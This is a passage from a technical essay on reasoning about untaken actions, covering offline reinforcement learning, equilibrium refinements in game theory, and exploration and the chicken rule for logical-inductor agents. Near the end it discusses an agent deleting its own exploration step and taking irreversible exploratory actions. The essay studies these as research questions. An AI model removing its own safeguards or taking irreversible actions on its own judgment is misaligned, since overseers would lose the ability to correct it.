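| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY thus loses on average in every group, though only narrowly in the first. It set the highest mean score yet on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Its results depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderately varied behaviour. On medium-quality datasets with little variety, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. Pessimistic methods have an advantage there, because the recorded behaviour is fairly good and the data cover little else.

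On one dataset from a medium-quality hopping robot, NEUBAY scored 54.2, less than half the best pessimistic method's 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8, but no single penalty suited every dataset. Across the D4RL locomotion tasks, small penalties made almost no difference on average, and the largest reduced the average score from 80.1 to 57.4. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty cut the average from 43.2 to 5.0, excluding two tasks where NEUBAY scored zero.

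Long rollouts were essential. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts ran for at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task, whereas earlier methods typically stopped after 1 to 20. When the researchers made truncation stricter, stopping rollouts at the level of disagreement that 10% of the recorded data exceeded, the average D4RL locomotion score fell to 22.5. In the failed runs, the learned values were far higher than the returns the policies achieved.

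Memory mattered less than the theory might suggest. An otherwise similar agent that saw only the current state scored 75.8 on D4RL locomotion, compared with 80.1 for NEUBAY, and 66.8 on NeoRL, compared with NEUBAY's 64.7. But it scored only 1.3 in the mazes. The locomotion results are therefore mostly evidence that long rollouts can replace pessimism as a control on overestimation, and only weak evidence that agents benefit from testing uncertain actions. *Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience* acknowledges that the D4RL robots are too complex to show where adaptation happens, and recommends using simpler worlds to study it.

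Like many others in the field, the researchers tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real task, so the method was not fully offline.

### Where the belief comes from

The data cannot tell a Bayesian agent what the unseen arm pays. In the example with constant payouts, a log that contains only the first arm is equally likely whether the second pays 0.9 or 0.1, so

$$\frac{P(0.9\mid D)}{P(0.1\mid D)}=\frac{P(0.9)}{P(0.1)}\cdot\frac{P(D\mid 0.9)}{P(D\mid 0.1)}=\frac{P(0.9)}{P(0.1)}$$

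The agent ends with the odds it started with, however long the log is, unless it thinks the people behind the log avoided the second arm for a reason. In that case, the lack of pulls is evidence. In NEUBAY, the starting odds depend on how neural networks happen to generalise where they have no data. Nobody chooses them, and a different architecture could give different odds.

The best reply is that a long future makes the exact prior less important. With 100 pulls left, two agents that put the chance of a good arm at 5% and 95% should both try it. But this holds only if a failed trial does little harm and can be undone. Suppose a bad arm also breaks the machine, so that the agent earns 0.1 and then nothing. The arm is then worth trying only if its chance of being good exceeds about 56%, and the two agents disagree again. An agent whose prior is too pessimistic may also never make the trial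 that would correct it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* suggests taking the prior from a large model trained on broad data about how the world behaves. That prior would be better informed, but it would still come from outside the dataset.

An ensemble is also only a rough approximation of the posterior. If every network happens to predict a reward below 0.5 for the unseen arm, the agent will not try it. Using more networks makes this less likely, and reducing NEUBAY's ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered its D4RL locomotion score from 80.1 to 65.9. The exact posterior is usually infeasible to calculate, and Ni and colleagues suspect that poor approximation is one reason for NEUBAY's weak results on narrow datasets. Still, the policies performed well even though individual networks made noticeable errors over long rollouts. A policy that has to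 do well across many different imperfect models may not need any of them to be accurate.

The Bayesian advantage in the slot-machine example disappears if the agent can't adapt after deployment, as when it has only one pull, no memory or no way to observe the payouts. The agent can adapt without retraining, because a policy with memory can change its behaviour while its network weights stay fixed.

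Existing benchmarks rarely measure this ability. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes scoring each policy over several consecutive episodes in the same world, with memory carried over between them, and averaging over many worlds. Some of the datasets would leave out a valuable action, so an agent could discover it only by trying it.

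## Trembling hands in game theory

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people do. Players need beliefs about moves that nobody expects, and the usual formula for those beliefs again gives 0/0. The main remedy is to assume that any player might make a move by mistake.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own plan. To check this, we have to work out what would happen if a player deviated, which depends on how the others would respond to a move that player's plan rules out.

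Suppose Ann can either stop, which gives her 2 and Bob 5, or continue. If she continues, Bob chooses between an outcome that gives Ann 4 and himself 1, and one that gives both of them 0. Bob plans to choose the second, so Ann stops. This is a Nash equilibrium, because continuing would give Ann 0 and Bob's plan doesn't affect his payoff when Ann stops. But if Ann did continue, Bob would do better to choose the first outcome, which gives him 1 instead of 0. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) calls such plans incredible threats. As in the 5-and-10 problem, a false belief about an untried action costs the agent money, and she never sees anything that contradicts it.

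The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a first remedy in 1965, *subgame perfection*. It requires the players' plans to form an equilibrium from every point where a separate game could begin, including points that play never reaches. Bob must then plan to take the 1, so Ann continues. But some players cannot tell which of several unexpected moves led to their turn, and their best response depends on which one they think it was. Selten therefore introduced a stronger condition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975).

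### Perfect equilibrium

Selten's definition has three steps:

1. Require every player to give each strategy at least some small positive probability. These forced probabilities are the *trembles*.
2. Find the Nash equilibria of this restricted game.
3. Shrink the trembles to zero. Any combination of strategies that these equilibria approach is a *perfect equilibrium*.

In a simple game, one player chooses Top or Bottom while the other chooses Left or Right. Both get 1 at (Top, Left) and 0 otherwise. The pair (Bottom, Right) is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0.

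In the restricted game, each player must choose each strategy with probability at least ε > 0. If the second player chooses Left with probability ℓ, the first player's expected payoff is ℓ from Top and 0 from Bottom. Since ℓ is at least ε, Top is strictly better, and the first player gives it the highest probability allowed, 1 − ε. By the same reasoning, the second player gives Left probability 1 − ε. This is the only equilibrium of the restricted game, and it approaches (Top, Left) as ε shrinks to 0, so (Bottom, Right) is not perfect.

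Top beats Bottom for every positive ε and ties with it only when ε is zero, so taking the limit as ε approaches zero preserves a ranking that setting ε to zero would erase. An agent reasoning about its own choice could use the same method. If it takes the ten with probability ε and always receives ten dollars when it does, the probability of receiving ten dollars given that it takes the ten is ε/ε = 1 for every positive ε.

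Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided the players remember what they have done and learned. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996) note in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* that when two players move at the same time, the perfect equilibria are exactly the equilibria in which neither player uses a *weakly dominated* strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

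### Beliefs at a point nobody expects to reach

Selten's own example has three players. Ann hands the move either to Cara or to Bob. If Bob gets the move, he can end the game, which gives everyone 1, or hand the move to Cara. Cara then chooses Left or Right without knowing who handed her the move. The payoffs go to Ann, Bob and Cara in that order:

| Who hands Cara the move | Cara chooses Left | Cara chooses Right |
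|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| Bob | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

Suppose Ann plans to hand the move to Bob, and Bob plans to end the game. Cara never moves, but the plan still depends on what she would do, because if she would choose Right, Bob could get 4 instead of 1 by handing her the move. Let *b* be Cara's probability that Bob handed her the move, given that somebody did. Her expected payoff is *b* from Left and 2(1 − *b*) from Right, so Left is better only if *b* exceeds 2/3. Under the plan, Ann and Bob each have probability zero of handing her the move, so the ratio formula for conditional probability gives no value for *b*.

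Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, make such beliefs part of the solution. A *sequential equilibrium* consists of a strategy for every player and a belief for every point at which someone might have to move. Each strategy must be optimal at each point given the beliefs there, and the beliefs must be *consistent*. To test consistency, we replace the strategies with fully mixed ones, which give every move a positive probability, calculate the beliefs by the ordinary formula and let the strategies approach the original ones. If Ann slips with probability ε₁ and Bob with probability ε₂, then

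$$b=\frac{(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_1+(1-\varepsilon_1)\,\varepsilon_2}$$

As both probabilities shrink, *b* has the same limit as ε₂/(ε₁ + ε₂), which depends on their relative size:

| Ann's slip | Bob's slip | Limit of *b* | Cara's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 1/2 | Right |
| ε | 2ε | 2/3 | Either |
| ε² | ε | 1 | Left |

The slips vanish in the limit, but their ratio still determines what Cara believes and does. Changing the ratio can give any value of *b* from 0 to 1. The plan in which Bob ends the game is a sequential equilibrium because some trembles support it, and the definition does not require those trembles to be plausible.

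The game has another kind of Nash equilibrium, in which Ann hands the move to Cara, Cara chooses Right, and Bob plans to end the game if he ever gets the move. Here Bob's plan is unreasonable, because if Ann slips and gives him the move, he can earn 4 by handing it to Cara but only 1 by ending the game. Perfect equilibrium rules out this kind of equilibrium, although everyone earns more in it (3, 2 and 2) than in the perfect equilibria (1 each).

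People don't behave as the theory recommends. In *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) had volunteers play the game over many periods. In groups that stayed together, the outcome worth 3, 2 and 2 occurred 73% of the time and the perfect equilibrium's outcome 10%. Among players who changed partners, the figures were 37–41% and 16–17%. The volunteers had not settled on the imperfect equilibrium either, because the most common plan for Bob's role was always to hand Cara the move. These results are evidence against perfect equilibrium as a forecast of behavior, but weaker evidence about what an ideally rational player should believe.

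Sequential equilibrium is slightly weaker than perfect equilibrium, because strategies need to be optimal only in the limit as the trembles vanish. (Bottom, Right) in the earlier game is therefore a sequential equilibrium. Hillas and Kohlberg report that the two concepts give the same strategies for all but a small set of special payoffs.

The justification for consistency is also disputed. Kreps and Wilson claimed that a player could always derive consistent beliefs from some single alternative account of how everyone was playing. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that this is false, and took this as a reason to doubt the condition itself. Hillas and Kohlberg think later work makes consistency look more natural, since it follows if players' assessments would not change after they watched others play an identical game.

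### Which slips are reasonable?

Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* (1978) restricts the trembles by assuming that players are much less likely to make serious mistakes than minor ones. If one strategy is strictly worse than another for a player, its probability must be at most ε times the other's, where ε shrinks to zero.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, illustrate the difference with this game:

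| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The strategy profile (Middle, Centre) is perfect. Middle and Bottom both give the first player 2 against Centre, so the choice between them depends on how the second player might slip. Middle is better by 1 if the slip is to Left, and Bottom is better by 1 if it is to Right. If both slips are equally likely, Middle is still a best response. The game is symmetric, so the same argument applies to the second player's choice of Centre.

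This equilibrium is not proper. When the first player is expected to choose Middle, slipping to Left reduces the second player's payoff by 1, while slipping to Right barely reduces it. A slip to Left must therefore be far less likely than a slip to Right, which makes Bottom better than Middle for the first player. The only proper equilibrium is (Bottom, Right), where each player gets 3.

The example also shows that, oddly, actions players would choose only by mistake can determine which equilibria are perfect. Top is never better than Middle, and Left is never better than Centre, so the players have no reason to choose Top or Left. Yet if we delete both, (Middle, Centre) is no longer perfect, because Bottom then weakly dominates Middle.

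Myerson's assumption that worse mistakes are less likely is plausible when people take more care to avoid them. It is less plausible for a literal slip of the hand, which is more likely to hit the nearest button than the least harmful wrong one. The assumption also does little to help an agent that is uncertain about actions it hasn't tried, because the agent would need to know an action's value before it could say how unlikely the mistake is.

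### Conditional probability without trembles

The alternative is to take conditional probability as basic, as Hájek recommends, and never divide by zero. A *Popper function*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, assigns a probability P(*A* | *B*) even when *B* has probability zero. For each possible *B*, these probabilities obey the ordinary rules and P(*B* | *B*) = 1. The probabilities for different conditions must also fit together:

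$$P(A\text{ and }B\mid C)=P(A\mid B\text{ and }C)\,P(B\mid C)$$

Myerson's *conditional probability systems* apply the same idea to a finite set of possibilities, with a separate distribution for every non-empty subset.

Suppose an agent is certain to take a five-dollar bill, but a ten and a twenty are also on the table. It can believe that if it took one of the larger bills, it would take the ten with probability 3/4. If it expects to receive the face value of either bill, it must expect $12.50 given that it takes a larger one. But an agent that expects nothing from either bill also obeys the rules, as long as it expects nothing given that it takes a larger one. The rules make the value of a zero-probability action well defined and consistent with the agent's other beliefs, but they don't guarantee that it is accurate.

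Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, represent beliefs as an ordered list of probability distributions. Their example is a die:

1. It lands on one of its 6 faces, each with probability 1/6.
2. It lands on one of its 12 edges, each with probability 1/12.
3. It lands on one of its 8 corners, each with probability 1/8.

The agent compares two options by their expected utility under the first distribution. It uses the second distribution only to break ties, and the third only if a tie remains. Suppose one bet pays $1 if the die shows a 1, and another pays $1 if it shows a 2 or lands on any edge. The bets tie under the first distribution, so the agent chooses the second bet because it also pays on an edge. If the first bet paid $1.01, the agent would prefer it, however much the second paid for an edge.

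To condition on an event, the agent discards every distribution that gives the event probability zero and applies the ordinary conditional probability formula to the rest. For example, given that the die lands on an edge, each edge has probability 1/12. Every conditional probability is defined as long as each possibility has positive probability under at least one distribution in the list.

Ordered lists and trembles are two descriptions of the same thing. In their companion paper on equilibrium, Blume and colleagues turn a list of three distributions into a single one by mixing them:

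$$(1-r_1)\,p_1+r_1\bigl[(1-r_2)\,p_2+r_2\,p_3\bigr]$$

If *r*₁ and *r*₂ both equal ε, the edges together have probability of about ε and the corners ε². Once ε is small enough, the mixture ranks any finite set of options as the list does, apart from exact ties. Conversely, every sequence of trembles over finitely many possibilities has a subsequence that corresponds to a list. Slips with probabilities ε and ε² therefore belong to different levels, while slips with probabilities ε and 2ε share a level, with weights 1/3 and 2/3.

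This lets us restate perfect and proper equilibrium without mentioning mistakes. In the two-by-two game, the first player's list is "Right, then Left". Top and Bottom tie against Right, and Top does better against Left. In the three-by-three game, the list "Centre, then Left, then Right" supports Middle, but a proper equilibrium requires Right to come before Left because the second player would prefer Right to Left.

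Lists and conditional probability systems differ in when the lower levels affect an agent's choice. An agent with a list uses them to break ties even when nothing unexpected has happened, so it never chooses a weakly dominated action. With one of Myerson's systems, as in a sequential equilibrium, the agent uses its secondary beliefs only after an event contradicts its primary ones. When the levels don't overlap, they can also represent the agent's beliefs after a surprise. In *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, however, Lee (2012) finds this interpretation less appealing when the set of possibilities contains redundancies.

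### Infinite games and faulty mediators

Trembles are harder to define when a player can choose any number from 0 to 1, because no distribution gives all of these numbers positive probability. Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, use a growing family of trembles. With probability 1/*n*, the player picks at random from a finite set of actions, and both *n* and the set keep growing, so each action has positive probability from some point onwards.

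They also show that chance events must tremble. In one of their examples, a player can opt out and earn 1, or choose a number from 0 to 1 and lose that amount. A second player then sees a number, which is either the first player's choice or, if the first player opted out, a random draw. Opting out is clearly better, so the second player starts out certain that the number will be random. But a random draw has zero probability of landing on any exact number, and if only players tremble, only a slip by the first player can give the number she sees a positive probability. She must therefore conclude that the first player chose it, whatever the number is.

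Myerson and Reny avoid this absurdity by also slightly changing the probabilities of chance events. Some of these changes support implausible equilibria, so Myerson and Reny let the modeller specify which changes to allow. As with slips, beliefs after a surprise depend on which explanations were available beforehand.

In *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, Huang, Kline and Man (2025) study games in which a mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each player their part. In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best to follow this advice. Huang, Kline and Man assume that the mediator makes the mistakes, so one mistake can change several players' instructions at once. Their condition, like Selten's, rules out weakly dominated strategies.

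The source of errors can affect which outcomes are possible. An earlier proposal by Myerson attributes errors to the players and assumes that a joint mistake by more players is infinitely less likely than one by fewer. In one three-player game, that assumption leaves a single outcome, with payoffs of 1, 1 and 2. If the errors come from a faulty mediator instead, an outcome with payoffs of 3, 3 and 1 is also possible. It is supported by errors in which one two-player deviation is more than twice as likely as a related one-player deviation.

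### Slips and deliberate choices

A tremble is a mistake, but an agent considering an untried action wants to know what would happen if it took that action on purpose. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game, due to Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in which a mistaken action and a deliberate one lead to different outcomes. Ann can take a certain payoff of 2 or enter a second stage, where she chooses Up or Down while Bob chooses Left or Right. Up and Left give Ann 4 and Bob 1, Down and Right give Ann 1 and Bob 4, and any other combination gives both 0.

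If Bob treats Ann's entry as a slip, he can still expect her to choose Down, so he can choose Right. Entering is then worth at most 1 to Ann, so she takes the 2. This equilibrium is perfect, and even proper. But if Bob thinks Ann entered deliberately, he should reason that she would not give up 2 to choose Down, which gives her at most 1. She must intend to choose Up, so he chooses Left, and entering is worth 4 to her. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*.

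One reply is that mistakes are always possible, so a theory of rational choice has to include them. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote that true rationality "requires 'noise'". *Approximate truth of perfectness* similarly treats a game without mistakes as an idealisation of games in which players have slightly imperfect control. Hillas and Kohlberg disagree. They think a game without mistakes makes sense, and that a theory for such games is more general because we can always add the errors explicitly. Even if slips do happen, as when an agent deliberately tries every action now and then, Bob still has to decide whether Ann's entry was a slip.

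Another reply interprets trembles as uncertainty about what other people will do. Myerson and Reny state that perturbations need not be mistakes, and ordered lists make no reference to them. On this view, players should not allow for their own slips. In an example by Mertens, two people vote on which of them will make an easy decision. Each feels slightly worse about a bad decision if they made it themselves. In any perfect equilibrium, at least one votes for the other for fear of slipping. In van Damme's *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, each player trusts their own future choices but doubts the other's, so both vote for themselves. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) likewise points out that Selten's condition can permit weakly dominated strategies in games with several moves.

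This removes the slip from the agent's view of itself, but it leaves open what others would infer from an unexpected move. To test the original plan, Hillas and Kohlberg propose assuming that a rational player would make the move deliberately, then working out what could reasonably follow. The plan fails if every reasonable continuation would make the move worthwhile. If at least one would make it a bad choice, the plan survives, and the players' beliefs after the move matter little because a rational player won't make it.

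The test assumes that players still trust one another's rationality after an unexpected move. Critics such as Philip Reny and Ken Binmore question this, since the move may be evidence of irrationality. The assumption matters because, as Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine showed, every Nash equilibrium can survive if an unexpected move can mean that the game, including the other players' payoffs, is not as described.

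## Occasional exploration of every action

Trembles are hypothetical, so a game theorist can work out what the players would believe if slips were possible without anyone having to slip. With *epsilon-exploration*, an agent actually takes each action with a small probability ε, whatever value it expects from that action. Decision theorists studied this remedy for agents that reason about their own programs.

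### A market in logical statements

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) note in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume *logical omniscience*, the ability to perform every relevant computation. A logically omniscient agent that has its own source code knows what it will do and gives every other action probability zero. A more realistic agent hasn't finished computing its choice and can be unsure what it will do.

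*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) shows how such an agent could assign probabilities. The method works like a stock market. Each logical statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs, and another program slowly proves theorems, which settle the bets. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For large *n*, a share in "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" should cost about 10 cents, because traders could exploit any other price over many digits.

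The output of a deterministic program is also a logical fact. Traders can therefore bet on what an agent will do, and the agent can use the prices as beliefs about itself.

### A bet that is always void

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, restates the 5-and-10 problem in this setting, under the heading "Untaken Actions are not Observable". The agent chooses between the bills in each of infinitely many rounds. The five gives a utility of 0.5 and the ten gives 1. Each time, the agent looks up its expected utility given each action, and takes the five if its expected utility is higher and the ten otherwise.

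The agent can still take the five forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and buys and sells conditional contracts, which are void if their condition is false. The trader bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the five and 0 if it takes the ten. The other traders are too poor to move these prices much, so the agent takes the five and gets 0.5. The bets about the five were accurate and the bets about the ten are void, so the trader has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round.

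Traders can build these contracts from ordinary shares. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.2 that the ten pays out, given that the agent takes it. The trader sells one share in "the agent takes the ten and it pays out" and buys 0.2 shares in "the agent takes the ten". The sale exactly pays for the purchase, because the conditional probability is the ratio of the two share prices. If the agent takes the five, both statements are false and the trader breaks even. If the agent took the ten and it paid out, the trader would owe $1 and collect 20 cents.

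A better-informed trader can't profit from the false price, because its bets on the ten are void too, so the rule against unlimited profits allows the false price to last. Garrabrant shows only that some logical inductors fail in this way. Sam Eisenstat commented on the post that the agent would choose correctly here if the market were logically consistent and gave proven statements probability 1, since the payoffs are easy to prove. The example represents harder decisions, where the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience.

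### Forcing the bet to count

Garrabrant repairs the agent by adding two lines to its program. In round *n*, it follows the first line that applies:

$$A_n=\begin{cases}5 & \text{if } P_n(A_n=5)<\varepsilon\\ 10 & \text{if } P_n(A_n=10)<\varepsilon\\ 5 & \text{if } E_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)>E_n(U_n\mid A_n=10)\\ 10 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *Aₙ* is the action, *Uₙ* is the utility, and *Pₙ* and *Eₙ* are the market's probabilities and expected values. If the agent is too sure that it won't take an action, it takes that action.

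This program explores without randomness. Suppose the market still undervalues the ten, and its probability that the agent takes the ten stays below ε. The agent then takes the ten every time, so traders can buy shares in "the agent takes the ten" for less than ε and collect $1 each. Their buying pushes the price up. Once the price is above ε, the agent goes back to the five, the shares become worthless and the price falls. The price ends up close to ε, and the agent takes the ten in about a fraction ε of rounds, at moments the market can't predict. Garrabrant's talk *What would I do self prediction in simple algorithms* (2020) uses the same method to make a program go left with any chosen frequency.

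Whenever the agent takes the ten, the contracts about it take effect and the trader loses money. Eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down, and the agent's expected utility for the ten rises towards 1. The agent then takes the ten in all but about an ε share of rounds. (Strictly, the share of rounds in which it takes the five returns to ε or lower again and again, but it need not stay there.)

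Suppose ε is 0.01 and the trader can afford 50 losses. The agent needs about 5,000 rounds to bankrupt the trader. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent collects about $75,000, compared with $50,000 for always taking the five and $100,000 for always taking the ten.

Exploration must be unpredictable to the agent itself, as *Embedded Agency* points out. If the agent explored in every hundredth round, the trader could bet against the ten in the other 99 and never lose. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) considers an easily predicted source of randomness and finds the same problem. The agent can predict which action it will take, so its estimates for the others may again be undefined or poor.

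A comment on Garrabrant's post proposes that the agent only believe it might explore, with added traders keeping the probability of every action above ε. Eisenstat replies that the misleading trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the ten. A positive probability makes the conditional expectation well defined, but not necessarily accurate. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent always takes the left path and believes that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would then be malfunctioning. If that is why it always goes left, its reasoning has gone wrong, even though it assigns going right a positive probability.

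### The chicken rule

Agents that search for proofs have a cheaper remedy, which Vladimir Nesov devised. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, applies it to an agent that can consult an idealised device that says whether a statement is provable in a formal system S. The agent follows three steps:

1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility *u* such that S proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets *u*".
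3. Take the action with the highest *u*.

Step 1 is called the *chicken rule* because the agent is "playing chicken with the universe". In the 5-and-10 problem, S can prove from the payoffs alone that the agent gets 10 if it takes the ten. Suppose S also proved that the agent gets 0 if it takes the ten. The agent can't get both 10 and 0, so S would prove that it doesn't take the ten. By step 1, the agent would then take it, and S would have proved something false. If S proves only true statements, this can't happen, so the agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the ten.

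Unlike epsilon-exploration, the chicken rule never makes the agent take a worse action as long as S proves only truths, because step 1 then never applies. Including the rule in the program is enough to keep S from proving which action the agent rejects. Someone using a stronger formal system can still prove that the agent takes the ten.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, asks whether an agent could do without the chicken rule. He studies agents that test possible utilities for each action in a known order and accept the first one they can prove. If such an agent first tests 5 for the five-dollar bill and 0 for the ten, it takes the five. He proves that the only search strategy that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs is to start with the highest possible utility for every action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If S proved that the agent rejects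 an action, then "if it takes this action, it gets the highest utility" would count as true, and the agent would favor the action it supposedly rejects. The result covers only this simple class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen finds the remedy unappealing because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge.

In a comment on *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), Abram Demski describes this proof-based reasoning as the limit of ε-exploration as ε goes to zero. The agent never explores in the real world, but it does in some of the alternative worlds that the axioms of S don't rule out. This makes the chicken rule similar to a vanishing tremble. Demski adds that this reasoning seems to work only when the agent already knows the logical structure of its situation, so an agent that has to learn what its actions do must sometimes take them.

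### Exploring less and less

An agent with a fixed exploration rate ε never stops making deliberate mistakes. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which credits the idea to Garrabrant, describes how to reduce the rate towards zero without letting misleading traders survive. The total amount of exploration must still be infinite, because a rich enough trader could survive any finite amount.

If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ in round *n*, it explores only about once in total, because these probabilities add up to 1. If the probability is 1/*n*, the sum is infinite, although the first million rounds contain only about 14 explorations. But a trader that bets against the ten only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on still faces only about one exploration in total. According to a comment on Garrabrant's talk, every easily computed rate that falls to zero has this weakness, because a trader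 can pick a sparse enough set of rounds.

The solution is to spread exploration over every set of rounds that a trader could pick out. Give each efficiently computable set *X* a positive weight *p*(*X*), with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of exploring in round *n* is then

$$\sum_X p(X)\,X_n,\qquad X_n=\begin{cases}1/k & \text{if } n \text{ is the } k\text{th member of } X\\ 0 & \text{if } n \text{ is not in } X\end{cases}$$

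The sum tends to zero as *n* grows, but the agent still explores infinitely often within each set. For example, if the powers of two have a weight of 0.01, the agent explores in round 2²⁰ with probability at least 0.01/20 = 0.0005, about 500 times the rate of 1/*n*. The guarantee applies only in the very long run. If we count only this set's contribution, the trader might have to bet on about 10⁴³ powers of two before the expected number of explorations reaches one.

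Slow feedback also complicates the obvious proof that exploration continues. The proof relies on traders who profit when the market overestimates the probability of exploration, and these traders could run up unlimited debts while waiting to learn whether the agent explored. *A Difficulty With Density Zero Exploration* (2018) raises this problem, but a later update resolves it by assuming a suitable time limit for the feedback.

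### Learning from simpler agents

According to a comment on *Musings on Exploration* (2018), exploration can be useful even for a choice that an agent makes only once. Each round of the logical-induction problem has its own program, so we can treat the rounds as different agents that each choose once. An agent then learns mostly from explorations by similar but simpler agents, whose choices it can compute. In the comment's example, an agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ simulates one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ in the same problem. Some agents will make an irreversible mistake while exploring, but with a small ε, most will not.

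According to the reply to this comment, learning from others doesn't reduce the agent's own exploration, because the standard design still explores infinitely often. The method also works only if the agent can compute the simpler agent's results. It can do this in the 5-and-10 problem by reading the payoffs from the source code, but in the unseen-arm problem, simulating someone pulling the second arm doesn't show whether the real arm pays.

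### Errors grow as actions become rarer

Even an agent that explores has weaker guarantees about the actions it rarely takes. *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem from Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) about estimates made by programs with limited time. In one of Kosoy's examples, a person uses quick mental arithmetic to estimate a 22% chance that 7,614,829 is prime. An estimator is optimal, roughly, if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average squared error.

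Let *L* be an event with probability *p*, such as taking the ten, and let *f* be a bounded quantity, such as utility. The theorem starts with optimal estimators of two things: whether *L* happens, and a quantity equal to *f* if *L* happens and 0 otherwise. Dividing the estimate of that quantity by the estimated probability of *L* gives an optimal estimate of *f* given *L*, but the permitted error is larger by a factor of 1/*p*. To see why, let *e* be the error of the conditional estimate, and let 1_L equal 1 if *L* happens and 0 otherwise. Then

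$$E[1_L\,e]=p\,E[e\mid L],\qquad\text{so if } \bigl|E[1_L\,e]\bigr|\le\delta,\ \text{ then } \bigl|E[e\mid L]\bigr|\le\frac{\delta}{p}$$

With δ = 0.001, the limit on the average error is 0.002 for an action that the agent takes half the time and 0.1 for one it takes 1% of the time. For an action taken 0.1% of the time, the limit is 1, which rules out no errors when utilities are between 0 and 1. The same factor of 1/*p* makes importance weights large for rare actions.

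*Musings on Exploration* concludes that estimates for rare events are worse in general, but the theorem shows only that they *can* be worse, because it gives only an upper bound on the error. An agent that knows the payoffs may estimate a rare action perfectly. Still, lowering the exploration rate ε makes a correct ranking harder to guarantee. The two bills differ by 0.5 in utility, so even if the agent values the five correctly, it needs δ/ε below 0.5 to be sure of ranking them correctly. If ε falls towards zero, δ must fall with it and stay below ε/2.

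### Objections to exploration

Exploration is dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If every decision includes a fatal option that the agent takes with probability 0.001, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions. Lowering the exploration rate over time doesn't remove the danger. *Density Zero Exploration* still requires infinitely many explorations and acknowledges that this conflicts with never taking a fatal action.

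*Musings on Exploration* proposes exploring only when the agent thinks an action is not a trap and expects the information gained to be worth more than what it gives up by exploring. AIXI, an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments, already explores for this reason. Garrabrant's agent can't, because it scores each round separately and so ignores the value of information for later rounds. The post accepts that AIXI can get stuck if its prior assigns too much probability to traps, and suggests that the agent let a human decide when it suspects one. A commenter replies that no agent can be almost certain of handling every trap, and that the most we can ask is that it choose well given our own beliefs.

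An agent might also remove its own exploration step. At any moment, its best current plan has a higher expected utility without random deviations than with them, so *Musings on Exploration* predicts that an agent will delete the step as it becomes more capable. A commenter on the post replies that an agent would keep the step if it recognised that it needs exploration to reason about alternatives. This reply is more convincing for the chicken rule, which does not reduce the agent's expected utility, than for real exploration. An agent that wrongly expects to get nothing from taking the ten thinks that exploring with ε = 0.01 costs it 5 cents per round, when it actually gains 5 cents, so the false belief that exploration would correct also gives the agent a reason to delete the exploration step. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study more generally when agents would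 preserve their own properties, and sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

Another critic calls exploration "a hack" that good decisions shouldn't need. On this view, an agent is uncertain about its choice until it has finished thinking, because it might still find a good argument for any option. One reply is that nearly all algorithms for slot-machine problems explore, since otherwise they could underestimate an arm forever. The critic answers that those algorithms explore to gain information for later rounds, not to make the estimates in a one-off choice well defined. Learning from simpler agents partly meets this objection, because it gives exploration an informational purpose even in a one-off choice.

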